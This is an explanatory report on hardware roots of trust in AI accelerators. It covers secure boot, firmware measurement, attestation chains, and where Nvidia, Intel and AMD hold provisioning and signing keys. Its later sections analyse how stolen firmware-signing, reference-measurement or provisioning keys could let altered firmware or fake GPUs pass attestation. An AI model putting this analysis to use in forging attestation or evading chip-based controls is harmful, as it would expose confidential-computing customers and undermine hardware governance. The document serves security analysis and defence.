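# Theft of Keys and Designs from Chipmakers as a Threat to Hardware Security in AI Accelerators

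## What is a hardware root of trust?

A hardware root of trust is the small, fixed part of a chip that all of the chip's later security checks depend on. It consists of read-only code, cryptographic keys and fuses, which are bits that the maker can set once and nobody can reset. AI accelerators, the data-centre chips such as GPUs and TPUs that train and run AI models, contain a root of trust. At start-up, it checks the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own control processors. Later, it gives remote parties evidence that the chip is genuine and loaded the firmware they expected.

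In a layered machine, the "root" is the lowest component. Each component can check the one above it, but there is nothing beneath the root to check it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that sets out standard vocabulary for the field, uses "roots of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them. In a chip, the maker typically vouches for these components.

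Many roots of trust are proprietary, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source design for data-centre chips, including GPUs and TPUs. Its published specifications are detailed enough to follow the mechanism step by step.

### Keys, hashes and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A 48-byte hash, the length Caliptra mostly uses, can therefore stand in for a firmware file of many megabytes.

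Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner runs an algorithm on the message's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but the public key does not help them make a new one. A device that only checks signatures therefore needs no secrets. However, a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key made it. If a thief has a copy of that key, no mathematical test can distinguish the thief's signatures from the owner's.

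A public key does not show whose it is, so an organisation called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a particular company, server or chip. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root certificate, which the top authority signs with its own key. A checker who already holds the root certificate can follow this chain down to verify a chip it has never encountered. Anyone who steals a private key from high in the chain can issue certificates that pass the same check.

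### Secure boot

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs only if its signature is valid. CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra's read-only code gives the following sequence, slightly simplified:

1. The chip powers on and runs its read-only code, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The code loads a bundle of firmware. The front of the bundle holds the maker's public keys and signatures.
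3. The code hashes the list of the maker's keys and compares the result with a 384-bit value in the fuses. If the two differ, the boot fails.
4. The code reads another set of fuses to see whether the maker has retired the key that signed this bundle.
5. The code checks the signature on the bundle's header. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each piece of firmware, so the header's signature covers everything in the bundle.
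6. The code compares the firmware's security version number with the number in the fuses, which stops anyone from reinstalling an old version with known flaws.

Once running, the firmware can check the next stage in the same way. The fuses hold a hash instead of the keys because the keys are large. One public key that Caliptra accepts, for a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, takes up 2,592 bytes.

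The chip can complete this sequence without holding the firmware-signing key, the private key the maker uses to sign firmware. Someone who dismantled the chip and read the fuse value from step 3 would learn only a hash of public information. The maker keeps the private key, and one signature made with it is valid on every chip whose fuses hold the same hash. Caliptra's design spreads the risk a little because each bundle carries two signatures from the maker, made under different mathematical schemes, so a forger would presumably need both private keys. Bundles can also carry signatures from the chip's owner, such as a cloud company.

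### Measurement

A measurement is a hash that records which firmware or configuration the chip loaded. Unlike a signature check, a measurement doesn't block anything, so a chip that only measured its firmware would still run a malicious version and accurately record it. TianoCore's *Looking Forward*, a document from an open-source firmware project, explains that the record is meant to support attestation later.

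Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine with three layers. Read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The record is worthless if a malicious bootloader can rewrite its own entry, so the read-only code has to sign that entry or put it somewhere the bootloader cannot tamper with. A common solution is a register that software can add to but not overwrite. When a new measurement $m$ arrives, the hardware replaces the old value $r$ with

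$$r' = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, and later software cannot steer it back to an innocent-looking value. Caliptra has 32 such registers.

Measurement reveals problems that secure boot does not block. If the maker finds a serious flaw in firmware it signed last year, the old signature is still valid, so the chip will accept that version until someone raises the minimum version number in its fuses. But the flawed version's measurement differs from the repaired one's, and a remote party can detect the difference. A chip can also run genuine firmware in a debugging mode that gives an operator access to unencrypted registers, so CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to measure configuration as well as code.

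### Attestation

Attestation lets a remote party check these records. The chip produces a signed report of its identity and measurements, and a program called a verifier decides whether to accept it.

Suppose a hospital rents an accelerator in a cloud data centre and wants to check that the chip is genuine and running approved firmware before sending patient records. The hospital's verifier picks a random number, say 7301 (real ones are far too long to guess), and sends it to the chip. The chip joins 7301 to its measurements, signs the result with its attestation key, and returns the signed report with its certificates. The verifier follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate, of which it already has a copy, then checks the report's signature and confirms that the report contains 7301. Finally, it compares the measurements with the reference measurements, the maker's signed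 list of the values that approved firmware should produce. If everything matches, the hospital sends the data.

The random number prevents replay. Without it, a dishonest cloud operator could record a good report from an honest machine and send it months later from a different one. Even a fresh report describes the machine only at the moment of signing, so it may not reveal an intruder who later exploits a flaw in running software.

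A chip's attestation depends on its device identity key, a private key unique to that chip. In Caliptra, the read-only code can take a 512-bit value from the chip's own random number generator during manufacture and burn it into the fuses. At each cold start, the code derives the device identity key from that secret and keeps it where software cannot read it. The matching public key goes to the maker's provisioning authority, the certificate authority that certifies that such keys belong to genuine chips. Nvidia's GPUs use a longer version of this arrangement, with a chain of five certificates between the attestation key and the company's root, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

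A factory can also generate keys outside the chips and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the maker must then protect both the machine that generates the keys and the whole path to the chip, and that each key must exist unencrypted somewhere along the way. Encrypting the path helps, but it requires other keys that must also have been delivered securely. Generating the key on the chip avoids most of these problems, but an attacker who can insert their own public key into the process may get the maker to certify it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that in either case, attackers who compromise provisioning can forge the evidence that attestation relies on.

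### Trusted execution environments

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Data in use is harder to protect, because a processor normally has to work on it in readable form, and whoever controls the machine's operating system can usually read it too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent this. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE by three properties in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022): unauthorised parties cannot view the data inside, alter that data, or alter the code running there. The consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by processing it in a hardware-based TEE that supports attestation.

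Unlike traditional security, the technology treats the machine's owner as an adversary. The Consortium's list of unauthorised parties includes the host's operating system, the system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the infrastructure. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation, lists the cloud operator, other customers on the same machine, and malicious insiders on the customer's own side.

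On an AI server, the protected area has to cover both the main processor and the accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor keeps the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory that the host cannot read, and Nvidia GPUs start in a confidential mode. The hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs. Each GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation chain has passed validation. The system is meant to keep the operator from accessing the model's weights (its learned numbers), the users' prompts and the generated text.

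Attestation is essential to this arrangement. A company running a valuable model on someone else's hardware can ship the model encrypted and set its key server to release the decryption key only in exchange for a valid attestation report. Without that step, the secrets could go to a machine with no protection. For this reason, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) excludes protected virtual machines from the definition if nobody checks their attestation.

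Sources disagree about how much protection excluding the owner provides in practice. The Consortium's stated goal is only to make spying by the owner or operator economically or logically unviable. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that current products do not stop even targeted, active attacks by a determined administrator, and recommends them as an additional layer of defence. Physical access is a particular weak point. The Consortium counts simple physical attacks, such as tapping a memory connection, among the threats that the technology should address, while ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) adds that an attestation report does not identify who operates the machine,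 so a remote user cannot easily judge how likely a physical attack is.

### Why the chip's maker becomes a target

The Consortium presents hardware protection as a way to reduce the number of parties a user has to trust. It can remove the need to trust operating system and driver vendors, makers of other components, and service providers and their administrators, but not the chip's maker. The maker supplies the hash in the fuses, the root certificate and the reference measurements, and every check described above ultimately relies on one of them. Confidential computing therefore moves trust from the machine's owner to the chip's maker. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists trust in the vendor's key hierarchy among the requirements of Nvidia's scheme.

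Trusting the chipmaker instead of the cloud operator may well be a good trade, because the chipmaker has less opportunity to look at a particular customer's data and can afford serious security. But it also concentrates the risk. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier that accepts a manufacturer's endorsement may be accepting every device the manufacturer vouches for. An intruder who copies the right keys from the chipmaker could endanger chips of the same type anywhere, not just the machines in one data centre. A customer can limit this risk by configuring the verifier to accept only the keys of specific chips, though this becomes laborious with a large fleet.

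The designs offer little defence against such a theft. ANSSI's list of possible attackers includes the manufacturer, anyone in its supply chain who can copy the private keys held in hardware, and anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier, all of whom it notes are "explicitly out-of-scope" for confidential computing. The Consortium likewise excludes attacks on the generation and injection of keys. CHIPS Alliance calls operational security during manufacturing critical, because eavesdroppers could otherwise steal the secrets from which device identities derive, but leaves it outside Caliptra's specification. These exclusions do not mean that the attack is unlikely, only that preventing it is left to the maker's own security.

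An intruder at a chipmaker could take three kinds of loot:

- **Signing keys.** With the firmware-signing keys, a thief could produce firmware that passes secure boot as if the maker had approved it. Private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's secure-boot system for PCs, have already leaked from the computer maker MSI.
- **Attestation secrets.** These include the private keys of the provisioning authority and any device identity keys, or the secrets behind them, of which the maker has kept copies. They could make a fake or altered device pass as a genuine one.
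- **Designs of the security subsystem.** This is the part of the chip's design that implements the root of trust, including its security processors and their code. A design signs nothing, and Caliptra's is public on purpose, so its loss need not be fatal. It can still point a thief to unknown flaws, and sometimes it contains secrets of its own. Caliptra, for example, relies on a key in the chip's logic to unscramble the device secret in the fuses, and a thief with a maker's finished chip design might find that key there.

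## How does an AI accelerator prove that it is genuine, and which keys does its maker hold?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs probably have the best-documented chain of trust of any AI accelerator, although outsiders pieced much of it together. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the Hopper-generation H100. It has published overviews, patents and the source code of some drivers, but most of the firmware and hardware specifications remain secret. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University ran an H100 in confidential mode, added monitoring code to the open-source drivers, intercepted calls from closed-source libraries, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They could see what passed between the main processor and the GPU, but not what happened inside the GPU. They therefore observed the messages and certificates directly, but partly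 inferred which internal processor does which job.

### The boot chain

Besides the cores that do the AI arithmetic, an H100 contains three small control processors that matter for its security. An Nvidia engineer gave their starting order in a developer-forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* (2024). With details from the IBM and Ohio State researchers, the sequence is:

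1. **External root-of-trust chip.** Some boards carry this separate chip, a Microchip CEC1736, beside the GPU. It starts first and checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor.
2. **Foundation Security Processor (FSP).** The FSP starts from read-only code inside the GPU. That code checks the FSP's firmware a second time. Once running, the FSP checks the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor.
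3. **GPU System Processor (GSP).** The first piece of firmware copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it. The GSP then manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver.
4. **SEC2.** This secure processor sets up the GPU's protected memory, and decrypts or verifies work that arrives from outside.

The GPU can check the FSP's firmware by itself, but the external chip checks it too. According to the engineer, the external chip controls the board's flash memory and every update to it, so it makes sense for the same chip to check the contents. It can also attest to those contents separately from the GPU.

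The handover from the FSP to the GSP is the easiest part to study because it passes through the driver. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the GSP's first firmware, a 384-bit hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. The FSP runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. But a forger could send their own public key and a signature that matches it, so the check is useful only if the FSP can independently recognise Nvidia's key. Presumably the GPU stores a hash of the right key in its fuses or read-only code, as Caliptra does, but the documentation does not cover this.

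Nvidia ships the GSP's firmware with its drivers, so it can fix a flaw through an ordinary driver update. But Nvidia must sign new firmware regularly, so it cannot keep the firmware-signing key permanently locked away.

The last step of the boot is the least certain. The boot order the engineer gave implies that the GSP starts SEC2, but the researchers could not observe the handover because it happens entirely inside the GPU. Nvidia's own statements also differ on which processor produces attestation reports. It is the FSP according to a company talk and SEC2 according to the patents, while according to the forum thread an isolated section of the GSP's firmware signs the messages. The researchers think the evidence favours SEC2, which they describe as the only component with access to the device identity key. They also say the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security,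 because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer, who has to trust the whole GPU anyway. The choice matters more to anyone estimating how a key might leak, because a flaw in the only processor that can read the key is worse than a flaw elsewhere.

Nvidia also keeps some firmware secret. According to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia began encrypting firmware, starting with its T4 GPU, so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws. The GPU must therefore hold or derive another secret, the key that decrypts the firmware. If one encrypted file works on every GPU of a model, those GPUs probably share that key.

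### Certificates, measurements and revocation

Nertney describes the H100's device identity key as part of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair, with the private half in the GPU's fuses. The GPU uses the private key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The GPU calculates the attestation key $k$ from a fused secret $s$ and measurements $m$ of its firmware. In outline,

$$k = \mathrm{KDF}(s, m)$$

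where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way method of turning one secret into another. The GPU repeats the calculation at every full reset. The same firmware always produces the same key, while altered firmware produces a different one. A flawed version of the firmware therefore cannot obtain the key that belongs to its repaired successor, as long as the fused secret itself stays out of its reach.

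From the top, the five certificates in the GPU's chain belong to:

- Nvidia's root authority
- an authority for the GPU model
- a provisioning authority
- the individual GPU
- the GPU's current attestation key

The GPU supplies the bottom two certificates and Nvidia's driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

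The verifier then uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol to check with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, meaning declared it no longer trusted. Revocation matters more here than for an ordinary website, whose certificate soon expires. *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (Intel, 2026) gives a sample result for two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs whose identity chains expire on 31 December 9999. A chip needs a certificate that outlasts it, but such a distant expiry date leaves revocation as the only way to withdraw one.

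If the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the start-up firmware on the GPU's board). Nvidia measures selected registers that show whether the GPU has set up its confidential mode correctly, because hashing every register and all of the memory would be impractical.

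The verifier uses the version numbers to choose which reference measurements to download. Nvidia publishes these measurements in signed files, one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. The files have their own certificate chain with a different root certificate, and the verifier again uses a local copy of the root. In Intel's sample, the certificates for these files expire in late 2027. If the signatures and measurements all pass, the customer can switch the GPU into its "ready" state and start sending it work.

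Customers can run these checks themselves, but Nertney expects most to use the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. They send it the GPU's evidence and receive a signed token with the verdict. To block replays, the service stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects it if it is submitted again for the same GPU. The certificates used to verify its tokens are also valid for only 24 hours. A customer who accepts the token doesn't check the GPU's own signature, so the proof also depends on the secrecy of the key that signs tokens.

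Local checking removes that key from the process, but the customer still depends on Nvidia. Intel notes that a local verifier gets the reference measurements and revocation status from Nvidia's services. A site with no internet connection can use stored copies, although Nertney warns that the stored revocation data may be out of date.

### Why the GPU depends on a CPU TEE

A genuine GPU with approved firmware does not protect a customer by itself. The customer's data, program and Nvidia driver are in a virtual machine on the main processor before anything reaches the GPU. If the host could read that virtual machine's memory, it could take the data without attacking the GPU. Nvidia therefore requires a processor with a TEE of its own, usually Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

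The driver inside the protected virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the engines that copy bulk data. Because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, the driver encrypts data and leaves it in a shared "bounce buffer", from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The host can read the buffer, but it lacks the keys as long as the CPU TEE is not compromised.

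The CPU also has to attest to the driver. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security consultancy CENSUS, which tested H100 machines on Google Cloud, points out that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the integrity of the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the key exchange while the GPU accurately reports that its firmware is genuine. Only CPU-side attestation, with further checks on the virtual machine's software, can rule this out.

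Someone also has to link the two proofs, or a host could combine a good CPU report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. Intel's combined attestation did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests in April 2025, so CENSUS's engineers built their own link. They put a hash of their server's network certificate into the CPU's report, then obtained the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate. Intel's current service checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, and returns both results in one token, so anyone who relies on that token depends on secrets held by both chipmakers.

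### Blackwell and Rubin

The most important change in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is encryption over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Blackwell servers can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Nertney's 2023 paper described encrypted NVLink transfers between H100s, but the multi-GPU mode that Nvidia later released for Hopper encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons.

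The IBM and Ohio State researchers also expected Blackwell to support trusted I/O, which would let an attested GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly, but this has been slower to arrive. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list confidential mode for a single Blackwell B200 as generally available, but with a bounce buffer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still found bounce buffers in use in June 2026. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the link and authenticating the device in version 6.19, in February 2026. Trusted I/O will make the GPU's proof of identity more important, because a fake GPU that passed attestation could read the private memory opened to it.

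Blackwell's boot order is unclear. The researchers' reading of Nvidia's driver suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. On Hopper, the FSP does this. The Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP leading the boot on both generations, with no role for SEC2. Blackwell is a family of chips, so each description may be right for different chips in it.

Nvidia has published less about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds attestation for two of the networking parts around the Rubin GPU: the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network adapter. The adapter's arrangement resembles the GPU's. Nvidia installs one certificate in write-protected memory during manufacturing, and the adapter generates further certificates each time it starts. There seems to be no comparable public account of the Rubin GPU's own root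 of trust. Each additional server part that can attest gives Nvidia another identity to provision and protect.

### Where the secrets come from and who keeps a copy

When a factory injects secrets into chips instead of letting the chips generate their own, the maker has to decide whether to destroy the copies that remain outside the chips. An intruder who breaks into the maker years later can steal only the copies it kept, but one who is present during production could also copy the other secrets before the maker destroys them.

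**Nvidia** says it does not keep the H100's private identity keys. Nertney writes that the company retains the public keys and destroys all copies of the private ones during manufacturing. This wording suggests that copies exist outside the chip for a time, which fits keys being injected into the chip better than keys being generated on it, but Nertney does not say where the keys originate. For Blackwell, Nvidia says only that it fuses a private signing key into the GPU during manufacturing and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. The H100 statement may well apply to later GPUs too, but Nvidia's description of Blackwell doesn't mention copies of the key.

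Nvidia must in any case keep the keys of its certificate authorities. *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing v5.0* (Nvidia, 2026) describes where the company keeps these keys for the security chips in its network switch trays. A central service manages a common root authority, an intermediate authority is at Nvidia's headquarters, and each manufacturing facility has its own provisioning authority. GPUs may follow the same pattern, since their chain also has a provisioning authority directly above the device and a factory needs to certify every chip it makes. If so, some of the keys that can certify a GPU as genuine would be in factories, and Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. For the reference measurements of its networking devices, Nvidia uses a separate root with a subordinate authority for each product.

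**Intel** fuses two main secrets into each processor, a Root Seal Key and a Root Provisioning Key. Both date from Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an earlier TEE whose attestation machinery TDX still uses. In a 2024 support article, Intel says that it generates each Root Seal Key at random, burns it into the processor and removes all traces from its own systems. It keeps a copy of each Root Provisioning Key. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older SGX documents describe Intel storing these copies in a protected data centre, in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without letting anyone copy them out. Heise online adds that Intel itself no longer publishes documentation on the Root Provisioning Key.

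In the original SGX design, Intel creates the provisioning secrets at a dedicated key generation facility and shares them with its provisioning service. A processor can then prove to the service that it holds the matching secret and receive attestation credentials in return. In TDX, according to CENSUS, the processor derives an identifier from the Root Provisioning Key, and Intel's certification service uses that identifier to look up the right keys and firmware information. Intel has a practical reason to keep a copy of the secret because it needs to recognise its processors after selling them.

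Commentators disagree about how much power this gives Intel. CENSUS says that only Intel can access the private part of the Platform Certification Key, which certifies a processor's attestation key, and that Intel could therefore certify a replacement. Heise online says that the same key derives from both root keys. If so, Intel could not reconstruct it from the Root Provisioning Key alone, unless it had also kept the Root Seal Key that it claims to erase. The original SGX design is closer to CENSUS's view, because Intel needs only the provisioning secret to recognise a processor's provisioning key. Older Intel documents support the claim that Intel keeps one root secret for each chip, but it is only a suspicion that Intel also holds ready-made attestation keys or has kept the Root Seal Keys. Outsiders cannot verify that a company has erased a key, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel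 but does not support it.

CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements in a report instead of relying only on Intel's verdict. This can help against a careless or faulty verification service, but not against someone who could certify false attestation keys, because that person could also write the expected measurements into the report.

**AMD** issues a separate certificate for each combination of physical processor and firmware version, according to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. An SEV-SNP processor signs its reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from its firmware's version numbers. AMD's Key Distribution Service provides the matching certificate. AMD has published the certificate format since 2021, most recently in its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025).

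This arrangement raises a question about what AMD keeps. The confidential-computing company enclaive notes in *AMD SEV PKI* that a processor can calculate its keys for the current firmware version and all earlier ones. Repeated hashing gives this property. If $v_n$ is the secret for version $n$, then

$$v_{n-1} = H(v_n)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Firmware at version 8 can hash its secret to get the one for version 7, but cannot reverse the hash to get the one for version 9. When AMD releases version 9, its service must certify a new public key for every processor that installs it. AMD could do this if it kept a secret for each chip from which to calculate the new key. It could also have recorded the public keys for all possible versions at the factory. AMD's description of the service as a system of hardware security modules fits the retention of secrets, but doesn't prove it.

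Cloud providers can use a second type of key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, in place of the chip's own. According to enclaive, by design, AMD's service keeps the seed from which this key is derived, with a separate seed for each provider. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) also limits the scope of its root keys by giving each product, such as the Milan processor, its own root and intermediate keys, whereas Nvidia's switch-tray documents describe a common root.

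The different approaches to certification partly explain which secrets each maker keeps. Nvidia certifies the identity key once, and the GPU then certifies its own attestation key whenever the firmware changes, so Nvidia no longer needs the GPU's private key after the GPU leaves the factory. Intel and AMD both deal with a processor again after selling it, so they need either a retained secret or a detailed record. Nvidia's approach leaves less for a thief to steal from the company, although the provisioning authority remains. Operators can further reduce their dependence on factory secrets. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, notes that a Caliptra chip can derive a second identity from randomness added on delivery, so someone who extracted the factory secret earlier cannot reproduce the second identity.

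Much less is public about **AMD's Instinct accelerators and Google's TPUs** than about the H100. Neither company appears to have published a boot order, certificate chain or provisioning process in comparable detail. CHIPS Alliance lists both companies, with Microsoft and Nvidia, as founders of the Caliptra project, but this doesn't show that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra. AMD's documents on its Key Distribution Service concern its server processors, and Instinct may not work the same way.

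### Inventory of secrets

The table separates what the theft of one secret would affect from what a breach of the place that stores it would affect. For example, a Root Provisioning Key belongs to one Intel processor, but Intel's store of these keys covers every processor whose key Intel has kept. Entries with "probably" or "presumably" are inferences from the published designs.

| Secret | Who holds it | What one secret covers |
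|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | | |
| Firmware-signing keys | Nvidia | Probably one product line or generation |
| Firmware encryption keys | Nvidia, and presumably each GPU that decrypts the firmware | Probably one product line |
| Device identity key | The GPU; Nvidia says it destroys all other copies for the H100 | One chip |
| Attestation key | The GPU, which recalculates it at each full reset | One chip with one set of firmware |
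| Provisioning authority's key | Nvidia, probably at manufacturing sites | Probably one GPU model, or one factory's share of it |
| Model authority's key | Nvidia | Presumably one GPU model |
| Root authority's key | Nvidia | All products that use the root |
| Keys for signing reference measurements | Nvidia | One product line for networking devices, and probably for GPUs; all product lines for the root key |
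| Keys for signing revocation answers | Nvidia | Presumably all products that the service covers |
| Keys for signing attestation-service tokens | Nvidia | All GPUs that the service verifies; each certificate lasts 24 hours |
| **Intel processors** | | |
| Root Provisioning Key | The processor and Intel's HSM | One chip |
| Root Seal Key | The processor; Intel says it erases its own copy | One chip |
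| Fuse encryption key, which protects both root keys in the fuses | Presumably Intel and every processor that uses it | One processor design generation, according to CENSUS |
| Root authority's key | Intel | All processors that use Intel's SGX and TDX attestation |
| **AMD processors** | | |
| Secret behind the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key | The processor; AMD may also hold a copy | One chip |
| Seed for the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD's Key Distribution Service | One cloud provider's processors |
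| Root and intermediate authorities' keys | AMD | One product line |
| **All three makers** | | |
| Unpublished designs and code of the security subsystem | The maker, and presumably some of its suppliers | One product line, or several if the maker reuses the design |

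## What could a thief do with each kind of stolen secret?

The damage from a stolen secret depends on which security check relies on it. A thief could use some secrets to run altered firmware on real chips, and others to fake identities for chips that don't exist or impersonate ones that do. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the keys that sign firmware or certify identities for an AI accelerator, so most of this analysis is inference from published designs, mainly Nvidia's and Caliptra's.

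The thief nearly always needs access to a machine or to a customer's connection as well. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI models, states that a TEE's guarantees hold unless the compute provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. Stolen keys let someone else do the manufacturer's part without its knowledge. A dishonest cloud operator who obtained them could defeat the guarantees alone, while an outsider with the same keys would still have to break into a data centre or divert its traffic.

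### Firmware-signing keys

A thief with the firmware-signing key can alter a chip's firmware and sign the result. Secure boot accepts the altered firmware because its signature is valid. The thief also chooses the version number, so the firmware passes the version check. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes licences that AI chips would need in order to run, and lists this theft among the ways to defeat them.

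A thief with the signing key still has to install the firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia's threat model already assumes that a hostile host can rewrite the VBIOS and update other firmware. Signature checks are supposed to make this harmless, so a dishonest operator who has the key may need nothing else. The GSP's main firmware is harder to replace because the driver loads it from inside the customer's virtual machine. CENSUS notes that this file is part of the virtual machine's image, so replacing it would also change the CPU-side measurements.

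Two other signature checks could block the thief. The external root-of-trust chip on some boards checks the FSP's firmware separately, and if it relies on a different key, the thief would need both. Caliptra can also require a signature from the chip's owner. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, the chip refuses firmware that only the maker has signed. This stops an outsider who has only the maker's key, but not an attacker who owns the chip.

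Otherwise, the main defence is measurement. It works if something the thief cannot change measures the altered firmware before it runs. In Caliptra, the read-only code does this. It takes a secret $c_0$, the first piece of replaceable firmware $f$ and the chip's security state $d$ (for example, whether debugging is on), and in outline calculates

$$c_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(c_0,\; H(f) \,\|\, d)$$

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. The firmware receives $c_1$, a key pair derived from it, and a certificate that records the hash of $f$. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and a certificate that gives it away. It can misreport everything that starts later, because it measures the next stage and issues that stage's certificate. But it cannot change the record of itself, so a verifier that checks the first measurement as well as the later ones will notice.

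The H100 is harder to assess. Its firmware cannot overwrite the stored measurements, but firmware also assembles and signs the report. If that firmware were altered, it could ignore the stored values and report the expected ones. Nvidia has a partial safeguard, because the attestation key depends on firmware measurements and the key's certificate includes a firmware ID. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier returns, includes a check that this ID matches the report, but a match only shows that the certificate and the report agree. To catch altered firmware, the verifier would also have to compare the ID with an approved value, and *GPU Claims* lists no separate result for that comparison.

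A thief could do more harm if altered firmware could use the device identity key, which apparently only SEC2 can access. Altered firmware can't use the key if SEC2's read-only code locks it away after using it. But if SEC2's replaceable firmware can use the key, the thief could certify a false attestation key with it, and might even be able to copy it. By copying it, the thief could collect identity keys from one chip after another, and those would remain useful after Nvidia replaced the signing key. Caliptra allows only its read-only code to use the device identity key.

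One firmware-signing key probably covers every chip in a product line, including those already sold. Red Hat (2026) says that Nvidia's confidential computing protects workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and will do so on Rubin, but no public evidence shows whether these generations share a key.

### The key that signs reference measurements

On its own, this key would be of little use to a thief. They could sign a false list of approved measurements, but the chip would still refuse firmware that Nvidia had not signed. They could perhaps vouch for genuine firmware that Nvidia had withdrawn because of a flaw, or publish wrong values that make healthy GPUs fail the check. The key would be much more dangerous if the thief also had the firmware-signing key, because they could then sign altered firmware and approve its measurements.

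The false list also has to reach the verifier. Verifiers normally download reference files from Nvidia, so the thief would have to take over Nvidia's service, intercept the connection to it, or target a site that uses stored copies. The IETF describes a single public service that distributes files for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network adapters and switches. An intruder in that service could try to replace the files for all of these, but would need a suitable signing key for each.

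False reference files also leave evidence. To cover altered firmware, the thief must sign a second file for a version that already has one, or a file for a version that Nvidia never released. Anyone who kept the genuine file could show that the second one differs, but only if they compared the two.

### The provisioning authority's key

A thief with the key that a chipmaker uses to certify its GPUs could certify chips that do not exist. The thief could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify that it belongs to a genuine GPU, and use it to sign false attestation reports. Secure boot would not prevent this because no chip would be involved.

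Real GPUs would still reject altered firmware, and their own keys would stay secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a similar limit for a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency. The agency could add a fake TEE to a network, perhaps without detection, but could not necessarily decrypt the contents of a TEE that was already running. The thief therefore has to get customers to send data to the fake. A cloud operator could do this easily, but would presumably need other hardware to do the computing so that customers received sensible answers.

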